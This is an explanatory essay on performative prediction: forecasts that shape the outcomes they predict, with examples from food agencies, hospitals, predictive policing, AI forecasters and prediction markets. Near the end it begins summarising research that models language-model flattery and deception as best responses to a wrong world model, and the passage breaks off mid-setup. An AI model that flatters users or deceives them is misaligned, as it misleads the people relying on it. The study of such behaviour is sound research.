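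Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe all such effects with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. So θ represents both the forecaster's belief and its action. The map has sensitivity ε if the data distribution moves at most ε times as far as the parameters do. They measure how far the distribution moves with the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

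Their main theorem also involves the shape of the loss. Let γ be the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change, and let β limit how fast the slope of the loss can change with the parameters or the data. If

ε < γ / β

then full retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ. For a single forecast with squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is ε < 1. The food agency's ε is 0.8, the slope of its reaction function. The theorem thus requires the slope to lie between −1 and 1 throughout the range, which is why it can promise a unique stable point. It gives no guarantee for Armstrong's function, whose slope reaches 2.

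Every condition of the theorem is necessary. For example, if the loss is linear in the parameters, retraining can alternate between two extremes forever, even when the reaction is arbitrarily weak.

### Stable models and optimal models

A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, whereas a performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

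If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable model predicts heads with probability 0.75 when X is 1, which matches the true probability. The optimal model predicts 0.83, but the true probability under that model is 0.77. Its exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, so its average squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call lowering loss this way "steering", as opposed to learning. A forecaster with causation neglect may steer outcomes, but not deliberately, because none of its hypotheses includes the effect of its predictions on outcomes.

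For the food agency, the difference is much larger. Announcing x produces an average squared error of 0.1 + 0.6x − 0.6x². The error is highest, at 0.25, for the stable forecast of 0.5, so the agency's learning leads it to the least accurate forecast available. The error is only 0.10 for forecasts of 0 and 1. Accuracy alone would not be a good guide either, because these two forecasts are equally accurate, but announcing 0 leads to shortages in one year in ten and announcing 1 leads to shortages in nine years in ten.

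Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that stable and optimal models are close together when the reaction is weak. They bound the distance by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the agency, the bound is 1.6, which is larger than the whole range of forecasts, so it rules nothing out.

Stability is also much easier to check than optimality. An analyst can confirm that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produced and seeing whether it changes, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. To confirm that a model is optimal, the analyst would have to know what data every other model would have produced.

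### Strong reactions

Recent work has concentrated on reactions too strong for the 2020 theorem, which applies only when ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) showed in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, even with squared error and linear reactions. Computer scientists expect no efficient method for that problem. The difficulty comes from having many parameters. With a single forecast and a continuous reaction, a forecaster could find a fixed point by repeatedly halving an interval.

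Farina and Perdomo avoid the difficulty by allowing a mixture of models. A learner retrains on all its past data at every step, then chooses at random among the models it has produced. They prove that for suitable losses this mixture becomes stable under any reaction. After T steps, no single model would have done better on the mixture's data by more than an amount that shrinks roughly like log(T)/T. The result covers discontinuous reactions, which are common in practice. For example, doctors may treat only patients whose predicted risk exceeds a threshold. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies how to find such mixtures with as few deployments as possible.

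These guarantees cover stability but don't limit the loss. Armstrong's oracle also learned from all its past data and settled on stable forecasts with losses of 16 and 9. Perdomo had already shown that a stable predictor can match outcomes on average and still have the highest possible loss, as the food agency's predictor does.

Hardt asks what information a stable prediction retains. Suppose the average outcome is a baseline b, which does not depend on the model, plus s times the prediction. The stable prediction is then b/(1 − s). With s = 0.8, a region where harvests alone would cause shortages 5 per cent of the time gets a stable forecast of 25 per cent, and one with a baseline of 10 per cent gets 50 per cent. Both forecasts are five times the baseline, but they rank the regions correctly by baseline risk. The ranking can be wrong if regions react differently to forecasts. A region with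 a baseline of 20 per cent and s = 0.5 gets a forecast of 40 per cent, which is lower than the 50 per cent forecast for the region with a 10 per cent baseline.

Hardt also shows that regularisation, a penalty on large predictions, can stabilise retraining. With a penalty of strength δ, retraining converges when s is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. For the navigation app, a penalty of δ = 1 stops the growing swings, but the app settles on a forecast of 21.4 minutes for a journey that takes 42.9. Someone who knows s can recover the correct forecast of 30 minutes by multiplying 21.4 by (1 + δ − s)/(1 − s), which is 1.4 here. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularisation may, in general, eliminate meaningful equilibria.

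An outsider can recover the slope from three successive forecasts. Under full retraining, the agency's first three are 0.1, 0.18 and 0.244. The changes are 0.08 and 0.064, so the slope is 0.064 / 0.08 = 0.8. The outsider could then calculate the baseline as 0.18 − 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.1, without any data on harvests. Hardt's method requires a linear reaction that stays the same over time, and enough data in each round to measure outcomes precisely.

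### Learning from limited data

Feedback also magnifies ordinary sampling errors. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026), which studies several learners that shape one another's data, shows that if every retraining misses its target by at most η, the models end up within η/(1 − α) of the stable point. Here α is the factor by which exact retraining shrinks the distance to that point each round. For the agency, α is 0.8, so errors of 0.01 per round can leave it 0.05 away. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) derives a guarantee for which the data needed for a given precision grow as 1/(1 − α)². When α is 0.8, that is 25 times as much data as without feedback.

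Another problem arises when the people in the training data react to predictions differently from everyone else. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) analyse a worst case in which predictions are self-fulfilling in the sample but self-defeating in the wider population, so the model looks accurate during training and fails after release. They illustrate their results with German labour market records. Job centres offer job training to people with a high predicted risk of long-term unemployment, which helps them find work. As job centres send more people to job training based on the predictions, the guarantee of the model's accuracy in the population weakens.

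Learning is easier when the learner knows how people will react to its predictions. Kirev, Baltadzhiev and Konstantinov (2025), in *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity*, consider models that sort cases into two classes, such as patients whose disease will or will not progress. The stress of a pessimistic diagnosis might raise the probability of progression from p to p + a(1 − p). If the learner knows a, it can correct for this effect using only data from before deployment. Kirev and colleagues prove that for linear effects of this kind, any hypothesis class that is learnable without feedback remains learnable with it. If the effect could be anything, no method can guarantee success from those data alone.

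## Judging whether the learner will notice its error

Whether a capable learner notices that its model is wrong depends on whether its data contain any sign of the error, and on whether it does anything with the data besides updating. These conditions also determine whether one can object to this analysis that the monopolist would begin to doubt its model of demand, since it expects to sell 6.7 units at the high price and sells 2.

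### Why updating gives no warning

Bayesian updating compares hypotheses only with one another, because it rescales their weights to sum to one. If the data were a million times less probable under every hypothesis, the rescaling would cancel that factor and the weights would be the same.

Suppose the learner that settled on a heads probability of 0.6 for a fair coin sees 5,000 heads in 10,000 tosses. Its favoured hypothesis predicted about 6,000, with a standard deviation of 49, so the prediction was off by about 20 standard deviations. The learner is still certain of this hypothesis because the other three in its class were off by more.

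*Which misspecifications persist?* (Fudenberg and Lanzani, 2023) points out that the standard theory implies every misspecification lasts forever, because updating cannot add hypotheses. Such a learner could be stopped only by an observation that has zero probability under all its hypotheses, since every weight would then be zero and the weights could not be rescaled to sum to one. Esponda and Pouzo assume this never happens, so in their theory no observation refutes the model outright.

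### When a test can find the error

A test of fit measures how often the best hypothesis would produce data as strange as those observed. Under the monopolist's hypotheses, sales vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. Sales of 2 in a single period at the high price are 4.7 standard deviations below the prediction, which should happen less than once in 100,000 periods. The monopolist would notice its error if it ran this test.

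A more flexible model would make the error harder to notice. If the monopolist also had to estimate how much sales vary, it would attribute the misfit to noise and estimate a variance of about 2, twice the true value. Its prediction errors would then be about as large as it expected. They would still show a pattern, because sales would be slightly above its predictions at one price and far below them at the other.

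The seller that keeps output low, by contrast, cannot detect its error from its own data, because its best hypothesis fits those data perfectly. A test raises an alarm after certain sequences of data, and every sequence is as probable under the hypothesis as it is in reality. A test with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent will therefore raise the alarm 5 per cent of the time, whether or not the rival is reacting to the seller. Collecting more data at low output or using a more sophisticated test would not change this.

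Varying the output can. Suppose the seller produces high output in 30 rounds out of 300, chosen at random. On average, the rival will produce 2 units in 180 of the 270 low-output rounds and in 10 of the 30 others:

| Seller's output | Rounds | Rival produces 2 units | Seller's best hypothesis predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 270 | 180 | 171 |
| High | 30 | 10 | 19 |
| All rounds | 300 | 190 | 190 |

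A test on the total detects no error, because the seller chose its hypothesis to match the total. A test on the 30 high-output rounds does detect one, because the count is 10 where the hypothesis predicts 19, and a count that low would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. To notice its error, the seller therefore has to vary its output and then sort its records by output, but its model gives it no reason to do either. It believes that rounds at either output are equally informative about p, so even a very patient seller sees no benefit in experimenting.

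People overlook evidence in much the same way. *Mental Models and Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2024) cites research by Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein on Indonesian seaweed farmers who kept using pods of the wrong size. The farmers had plenty of evidence about pod size but did not examine it in a way that would have shown that size mattered.

Larger variation in the announcements also makes the error easier to detect. If the food agency alternated between announcing 0.4 and 0.6, shortages would follow in 42 and 58 per cent of years, and it would need about 150 years of records for that gap to reach twice its standard error. With announcements of 0.1 and 0.9, about six years would be enough, but the risk of shortage would be 82 per cent in half of those years.

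### Whether better models spread

Even if no single learner changes its mind, learners with better models might earn more and displace the rest. Fudenberg and Lanzani study this with a model of successive generations. Each generation fits its hypotheses to the previous generation's data and takes the action that looks best. Then a few "mutants" start to consider a larger hypothesis class. Hypothesis classes whose users earn more become more common, through inheritance or imitation. An equilibrium resists the mutation if behaviour can return to it when there are very few mutants.

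Every self-confirming equilibrium, such as the seller's low output, resists every mutation. The seller's model already fits perfectly, so a larger class of models cannot fit better, and the mutants may well keep believing and doing what everyone else does. This definition of resistance is lenient because it requires only that one possible course of events leads back to the equilibrium. Fudenberg and Lanzani accept that forced experiments would dislodge such equilibria, but they expect these experiments to be rare and to work much more slowly than changes prompted by a poor fit.

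Where the old model fits badly, a larger class will fit better, but its users may earn less. Fudenberg and Lanzani show this with a version of the monopolist's problem in which many sellers share a class that caps the intercept α at 40 and the slope β at 10/3. In one equilibrium, 1 seller in 36 charges the high price. Nearly all the data come from the low price, where sales are slightly better than predicted, so mutants, sellers whose class extends slightly beyond the caps, raise α. They conclude that the high price is best and earn 20, while the others average 66.7, and the better-fitting model disappears. The original class also has equilibria in which more sellers charge the high price. Once their share passes about 3 per cent, the poor sales at that price have more effect on the fit, and the mutants raise β instead. They charge the low price, earn 68 and spread.

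Larger improvements can also backfire. In another of their examples, a tax takes one sixth of income up to 5⅓ and eleven twelfths of anything above that. A worker can choose an effort of 3, 4 or 5 and earns an average income equal to that effort. The best choice is 4. Workers who assume a constant tax rate choose 5. Mutants realise that the rate may rise with income, but they estimate the rise from incomes close to the threshold, where it is very steep, and assume it is equally steep everywhere. They therefore choose 3, which is even worse than 5.

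Mutants can help others without prospering themselves. If the old model's users are indifferent between their usual action and another, data from the mutants' behaviour may lead them to choose the better of the two. Varied behaviour generally makes errors harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Lanzani find that people who overlook a correlation are more likely to keep doing so in a closed group with similar preferences, because they all act alike and produce little evidence about other actions.

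### Learners that doubt or abandon their models

A learner may also keep its hypotheses but trust them less. Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes an agent that values an action a at

V(a) = Σ μ(θ) · min [ E_p(payoff) + KL(p ‖ Qθ(·|a)) / λ ]

where μ(θ) is the weight on hypothesis θ and the minimum is over all outcome distributions p. The agent prepares for a bad case near each hypothesis, and the KL term stops it from worrying about distributions that are too far away. The number λ measures its doubt. Take an action that, on the agent's only hypothesis, pays 0 or 10 with equal probability. With λ close to zero its value is 5, the ordinary expected payoff. With λ = 0.1 its value is 3.8, so the agent would prefer a certain 4.

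In Lanzani's model, an agent's doubt grows when its hypotheses explain past data badly and shrinks when they explain it well. The long-run result depends on how strictly the agent judges the fit. A lenient agent blames most of the misfit on chance and settles on a Berk–Nash equilibrium. A demanding agent treats early failures as if they were long-run failures, and ends up guarding against the worst distribution consistent with the outcomes it knows to be possible. An agent that judges fit by comparing likelihoods, as a statistician would, keeps a moderate level of doubt. If it settles on an action, its doubt reflects how badly its best hypothesis fits the data from that action.

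The learner's behaviour may not settle. Lanzani applies the model to a central bank whose hypotheses explain the results of cautious policy well and those of aggressive policy badly. While the bank is cautious, its doubt about these hypotheses fades, and it becomes more aggressive. The results then surprise it, so its doubt returns and it becomes cautious again. The bank correctly suspects that something is wrong with its hypotheses but never finds out what. The seller at low output would not even suspect an error, because its model fits the data perfectly.

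*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies learners that abandon a model once they observe something impossible under that model. The paper contrasts two stories. In the first, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras, and local people start breeding cobras to collect it. The governor expected a payoff of −1 with the bounty and −2 without it, but gets −5. His model cannot explain this, so he adopts another and withdraws the bounty. In the second, a tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The tribe has never skipped the ritual, so it has never seen anything its model could not explain.

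The governor recovers so neatly partly because Halpern and colleagues assume that his fallback model is true. They also describe a learner that knows its models may be incomplete and assigns each action some probability of an unforeseeable surprise. Such a learner might experiment in the hope of a surprise, but only when its familiar options look poor. The tribe expects a payoff of 9 from a day with the ritual and 0 from a day without it, so it would skip the ritual only if it valued surprises very highly.

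### Why experimenting can lead to cycling

When outcomes are random, a learner may never see one that its hypotheses rule out, and it can keep switching between two false hypotheses. In an example by Halpern and colleagues, a learner chooses between going left and going right. One of its hypotheses says that right succeeds 75 per cent of the time and left 50 per cent, and the other says the reverse. In fact both succeed 50 per cent of the time. While the learner goes right, it succeeds half the time, as the second hypothesis predicts, so it comes to believe that left is better. It then goes left, again succeeds half the time, and returns to believing that right is better.

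Adding a third action shows how patience can make things worse. Suppose a success gives a reward of 1, and the new action gives 0.65 for certain. A learner that cares only about its next reward will sooner or later be so unsure which direction is better that it expects less than 0.65 from either. It then takes the certain reward, which teaches it nothing, so it keeps taking it. A sufficiently patient learner in the same position expects a little experimenting to reveal which direction yields 0.75, and accepts a short-term loss to find out. It never gets a lasting answer, so it keeps experimenting and earns 0.50 per round forever. Experimenting can help only if one of its hypotheses is true, but the learner is certain that one is, so its choice is sensible given its beliefs.

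When such learners consider only two hypotheses, the general conditions under which their beliefs settle are known. Fudenberg and colleagues credit these conditions to a 2017 paper by Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack, which allowed for learners that care about the future, and to later work by Bohren and Hauser on short-sighted ones.

The patient learner collects the data that would expose its error. It observes a success rate of one half in both directions, which neither hypothesis allows. Experiments correct a learner only if it also checks whether its hypotheses fit the data, or if one of them is true.

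### Experiments with people

People are not confined to a fixed hypothesis class, so they might do better than the learners in these models. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel tested this with the well-known mistake of base-rate neglect. They told students that 15 of 100 projects were successes and that a test gave the right result for 80 per cent of projects, then asked for the probability that a project with a positive test was a success. The correct answer is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41 per cent. Someone who ignores how rare successes are will say 80 per cent. Of the students, 56 per cent began with exactly the answers this mistake implies.

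The students then repeated the task for 200 rounds. After each round they saw whether the project had succeeded, and the screen listed all earlier results. A second group did the same task without being told the share of successes or the accuracy of the test. Each group had 64 students. The average answer fell from 64 to 54 per cent in the informed group and from 60 to 46 per cent in the uninformed group, so the students who knew more about the problem ended up further from the correct answer. The gap came from the informed students who had started with base-rate neglect. The other informed students did about as well as the uninformed group.

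Further groups helped to show why:

- When the researchers told informed students after the first round that their answer was wrong, but not why, the average answer after 200 rounds was 43 per cent.
- When students could fix their answer and stop paying attention, only half of the informed ones chose to see more than 20 rounds, against 94 per cent of the uninformed.
- When the screen added up the results and displayed the frequencies, the averages were 44 per cent with the information and 41 per cent without it.

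Esponda and colleagues conclude that a plausible but wrong model does harm by making people confident in their answers, so that they look at less new evidence and give it less weight. What people do learn may also fail to transfer to new problems. *Mental Models and Transfer Learning* (Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel, 2023) reports a related experiment in which most subjects at first broke a basic rule, that a positive signal should raise one's estimate and a negative one lower it. Many learned to follow the rule from feedback, but only half of those still followed it when the numbers changed.

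In these experiments, the feedback did not depend on what the subjects did. Two other experiments are closer to the example of the overconfident worker. Both test the theory behind it, from *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning* (Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, 2018).

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, gave 171 men an intelligence test and asked how they thought they had ranked. In each of six rounds, the men then had four attempts to guess a hidden number between −10 and 10. After each guess they saw a score. A better true rank, a higher hidden number and a closer guess all raised the score, and the men had tables showing which combinations of rank and number would produce it. If the hidden number is 0, a man who overrates his rank by 30 percentage points and never doubts it should guess about −6 after the first score and close to −10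 after the second.

The 79 overconfident men went wrong in this way, but by about 40 per cent less than the theory predicted. Their second, third and fourth guesses were too low by 3.7, 4.2 and 4.5 on average. In half of the rounds, the later scores depended on the first guess, so new guesses produced no new information, and in those rounds the men's guesses did not keep getting worse. This supports the theory's claim that the feedback from people's own actions drives the later errors. Some of the men revised their opinion of themselves, but almost 80 per cent of those who began overconfident were still overconfident at the end. In a later experiment with 155 participants, the score depended on somebody else's rank, and the overconfident participants were more willing to lower their estimate of that rank.

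Marray, Krishna and Tang (2020), in *How Do Expectations Affect Learning About Fundamentals?*, got a different result. Their subjects took five tests, and a computer marked only some of the correct answers as correct. The researchers inferred how harsh each subject thought the marking was from the subject's bid to take another test with accurate marking. Overconfident subjects thought the marking was harsher than other subjects did, as the theory predicts, but their beliefs did not get significantly worse from the first test to the last. The two results may be compatible, because about four fifths of the error in Götte and Kozakiewicz's data appeared after the first score, and Marray and colleagues first measured beliefs after subjects had seen their first marks.

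A program has no pride to protect and can easily tabulate 200 rounds, so two of the obstacles that people faced largely disappear for artificial learners. But the students who were told they were wrong could give up their formula and count outcomes instead, whereas a forecasting program with a fixed hypothesis class has no alternative unless its designers provide one. The experiments also provide little evidence about causation neglect itself, because nobody in either one had to discover an influence they didn't already know they had. The students' answers had no effect on the projects, and Götte and Kozakiewicz's subjects had tables that showed exactly how their guesses affected their scores.

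## Checking working systems for self-made evidence

A forecaster with causation neglect cannot test whether its forecasts change outcomes, but an outsider can, without knowing anything about the forecaster's hypotheses. The outsider usually needs some control over who sees which forecast, because records of forecasts and outcomes alone are rarely enough.

### Why good calibration proves nothing

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking calibration is a sensible test for weather forecasts, but it cannot detect a forecaster that has settled at a fixed point. The food agency that always announces a 50 per cent risk is perfectly calibrated, although four fifths of the shortages would not happen without its announcements.

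Plotting outcomes against forecasts also can't show whether the forecasts cause the outcomes or only anticipate them. In both cases, outcomes rise one for one with the forecasts of any calibrated forecaster. Calibrated rain forecasts, for example, produce this slope without causing rain, so the slope can't be treated as a reaction function.

Calibration is more informative when nobody retrains the model. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) consider a model that divides patients into two groups and a hospital that starts to treat only the group with the higher prediction. They prove that a model calibrated on the hospital's old records stays calibrated after the hospital adopts it only if, for each group, the treatment either stays the same or has no effect. In this setting, a model that stays calibrated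 without retraining has not changed patients' outcomes. With more than two groups the conclusion is weaker, because benefits to some patients could cancel harm to others with the same score. Retraining makes calibration uninformative, because it fits the model to the outcomes that the model's own use produced.

### Withholding and varying forecasts

Suppose the food agency has settled on announcing a 50 per cent risk of shortage in each of 100 regions. Households react only to the announcement for their own region, and silence has the same effect as an announced risk of zero. An outsider picks 20 regions at random and persuades the agency to announce nothing there for a year.

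| Announcement | Regions | Shortages the agency expects | Shortages that occur on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| None | 20 | 10 | 2 |

If the agency's hypothesis were true and shortages in different regions were independent, the silent regions would have two or fewer shortages in only about one in 5,000 trials. One year of data is therefore enough to reject the hypothesis, even though it fits the other 80 regions perfectly. The difference between 50 and 10 per cent is the full effect of the forecast. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle used the same kind of random erasure for training.

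Shoppers from regions with an announcement might empty shelves in neighboring regions without one. Shortages there would then rise, and the check would understate the announcement's effect. People who are used to hearing a forecast might also be alarmed when none comes. And when a forecast contains real information, people in the regions without an announcement lose a useful warning.

A gentler check keeps every announcement but randomly raises or lowers the announced forecast by five percentage points. Shortages then occur 54 per cent of the time after a forecast of 55 per cent, and 46 per cent of the time after a forecast of 45 per cent. A 10-point difference in forecasts produces an 8-point difference in outcomes, so the slope of the reaction function is 0.8. If the reaction is linear, the shortage rate without any announcement is 0.5 − 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.1. Hardt's method of recovering the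 slope from three successive forecasts would fail here because the agency's forecasts no longer change.

The gentler check needs more data. The outsider needs about 620 forecasts before the gap of 8 points reaches twice its standard error, which would take the agency a little over six years. If the true slope were 0.2, the outsider would need about 10,000 forecasts with the same variation.

Small variations can also miss a large effect. In the startup example, the chance of success is the same for every forecast above 0.85. An outsider who varied a forecast of 0.9 by 0.03 would therefore measure a slope of zero, although a low enough forecast would cut the chance from 90 to 10 per cent. Withholding the forecast would be more likely to reveal this drop, because it measures the forecast's total effect rather than only the slope at its current value.

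The easiest check is to compare outcomes between people who saw the forecast and people who did not, without changing the forecaster. This comparison can mislead because people choose what to look at. Households that already fear a shortage may be the ones that look up the announcement, and they might have hoarded anyway. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend removing this choice with a cluster trial, which gives a prediction model to randomly selected caregivers and compares their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. They consider comparing patients before and after deployment less reliable, because other policies may change at the same time.

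### Accurate predictions that harm patients

van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the danger with a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. A model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and the hospital reserves the therapy for patients with the best predictions. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital now treats the patients who gain nothing and leaves out those who would benefit.

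Doctors often judge such a model by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a higher prediction than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. As an invented example, suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours and half have slow-growing ones. Radiotherapy raises survival from 20 to 40 per cent for fast-growing tumours but has no effect on slow-growing ones.

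| Policy | Survival, slow-growing | Survival, fast-growing | Survival, all patients | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 20% | 40% | 0.71 |

The model appears to improve because more patients die. A calibration check would catch the problem at first, since the model still predicts 40 per cent survival for a group in which only 20 per cent survive. But if the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the model predicts 20 per cent, becomes calibrated again and gives the hospital a stronger reason to withhold treatment. The old records contain no untreated patients and the new ones contain no treated patients with fast-growing tumours, so neither set alone can show what the therapy does for this group.

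van Amsterdam and colleagues support their argument with proofs and simulations. They use no data from deployed models, so they establish that this kind of harm is possible but not how often it happens. Their simulations produced it without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. They also found the reverse case, in which a model helps high-risk patients so much that its AUC falls, and a hospital watching only accuracy might withdraw it. The proofs assume that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, and that the model adds a single yes-or-no feature.

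Some medical practice resembles the example. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. The researchers also note that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, and that monitoring this would not reliably detect the harm.

Clinical predictions can also be self-defeating. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on performative prediction, contrasts predictions of death with predictions of readmission to hospital. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from a patient with a high predicted risk of death, which makes death more likely. A high predicted risk of readmission may instead lead to follow-up care that prevents it. A model retrained on those outcomes could then predict a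 low risk for such patients, and the hospital might stop the follow-up care that was protecting them.

### Patrols that create their own records

In the 2010s, several American police forces used software that predicted where crime would occur. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models one such system, PredPol, as an urn of coloured balls in which each colour stands for a district. Every day the police draw a ball, patrol that district and put the ball back. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour.

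Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 11 per cent of its visits to district A and 10 per cent of its visits to district B. In the long run almost every patrol goes to A, because the police record the crimes they find on patrol and use those records to decide where to patrol next. If the two rates were equal, early luck and the initial records would decide the split. Crimes reported by residents weaken this loop, but Ensign and colleagues showed that they do not remove it. Their remedy is to give each discovered crime less weight the more likely the police were to visit that district. With the rates above, patrols then settle at about 52 per cent in A and 48 per cent in B.

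Here the forecasts can create the loop by changing only the records of crime, even if they have no effect on crime itself. The evidence is again a mathematical model with simulations, and it does not measure how strong the loop was in any city. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, and Santa Cruz, another early user, banned predictive policing the same year. A police force could test for the loop by sending out a random share of its patrols without consulting the predictions.

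### How accurate AI forecasters are, and who uses them

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024. In a newer contest, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, far too little to be statistically significant (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led by about 20 points.

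People also trade on these forecasts in prediction markets, where the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as a public estimate of the event's probability. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest such markets. This anecdote shows at most that some AI systems trade profitably.

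Many AI forecasts rely on market prices. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, Ding, Guo and Xu (2026) had four leading models forecast all 104 matches of the tournament. The share of forecasts that cited the betting market ranged from 12 to 100 per cent across the models, and no model's probabilities were more accurate than the market's. All four models picked the same most likely result in 92 per cent of matches. According to a pseudonymous analysis in *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, while submitting the price itself would have scored 70.9.

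None of these results shows whether AI forecasts change events. Footballers, for example, presumably play much the same whatever a language model predicts. A system that is accurate in a contest might be less accurate, or accurate for a different reason, once the people who determine the outcome read its forecasts. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists self-fulfilling predictions among the problems the field has to address.

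### Forecasters that make the same mistakes

When many forecasters agree, readers may take the agreement as independent confirmation. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much confirmation a crowd of language models provides. If N forecasters' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the crowd is worth

N / (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

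independent forecasters. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, had an error correlation of 0.70, so they were worth about 1.4. Adding more copies barely helps, because the formula never exceeds 1/ρ. In a simulated market, the ten copies chose the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy on its own.

The copies could see the market price before they traded, so some of the correlation might have come from copies following one another. But separate runs without a market gave almost the same correlation, 0.68, across four model families, so this cannot explain most of it. Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, the training step that makes a model favour answers people like. In one family, this step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. Pairs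 of models from different families had a correlation of 0.40.

These experiments used questions about common misconceptions, with answers that were already fixed. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) tested six models, all released before 2026, on real questions from Polymarket, another large prediction market. The models received only the question, without news or prices. The correlation between their squared errors was 0.42 for events that the main models could have read about in training, and 0.62 for later ones. The models' errors were therefore more similar when they had to predict the outcome than when they might have remembered it.

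Correlated errors matter for self-made evidence because shared mistakes could affect the outcome as a single public announcement would. Suppose ten AI systems each advise a tenth of the food agency's households, and together they have the same influence as the agency, a slope of 0.8. If one system overstates the risk of shortage by 10 percentage points, the true risk rises by 0.8 points. If all ten make the same mistake, it rises by 8 points, and the other nine forecasts and much of the outcome then appear to confirm each system's error. Researchers have measured the correlations, but the influence in this example is invented, and neither Begin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested for it.

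### Market prices as focal points

A prediction market might influence events even if few people learn anything new from it. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that people can coordinate by using a visible price to judge what others are likely to believe. A donor who sees a candidate's price fall may stop giving because they think other donors will stop too. Nechepurenko expects the effect to work mainly through donors, party leaders and journalists, but acknowledges that research on how public forecasts affect behaviour has found mixed and often overstated effects.

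The argument defines a price p as socially consequential if

|∂O/∂p| · σ(p) > δ

where O is the outcome, ∂O/∂p is the effect of the price on it, σ(p) is the volatility of the price and δ is a threshold. The first factor is the slope of a reaction function. Nechepurenko says that testing the theory requires an estimate of this slope but does not provide one. The second factor makes the definition too narrow for self-made evidence. A price that never moves has no volatility and so cannot count as consequential, yet the food agency's constant forecast of 50 per cent multiplies the risk of shortage by five.

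Nechepurenko's evidence comes from Polymarket prices during the 2024 American presidential campaign. After the June debate between Joe Biden and Donald Trump, the price of a Trump victory rose by 11 percentage points, but four hours later it was only 2 points above its starting level. After the attempt to assassinate Trump in July, the price again rose by 11 points and stayed there. Nechepurenko's index combines the persistence of a price move with the balance and concentration of trading. It predicts that the July move influenced people far more than the June one. The price changes are measured, but part of the index rests on rough assumptions about trading, and its predictions about donors and journalists are untested.

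The outside checks would be difficult to run on an election market. Nobody can hide a public price from a random half of the electorate, and each election produces only one outcome, whereas estimating the food agency's slope took hundreds of outcomes. A company whose chatbot gives forecasts to individual users could run the checks more easily, because it can vary or withhold forecasts at random and see what the users do. This would measure the effect on each person's behaviour, but the company would still have to infer the effect on a joint outcome such as an election.

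### Berk–Nash analysis of language models

*Epistemic Traps* applies the theory of misspecified learning directly to language models. It argues that flattery, hallucination and deception persist because they are the best response to a wrong model of the world, and it tests this on six model families. In its model of flattery, a user states something false, and the language model either agrees or corrects the user. Agreement earns a point with probability pS and correction with probability pH. The language model's hypotheses each contain a single number θ:

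- agreement earns a point with probability θ
- correction earns a point with probability 1 − θ.

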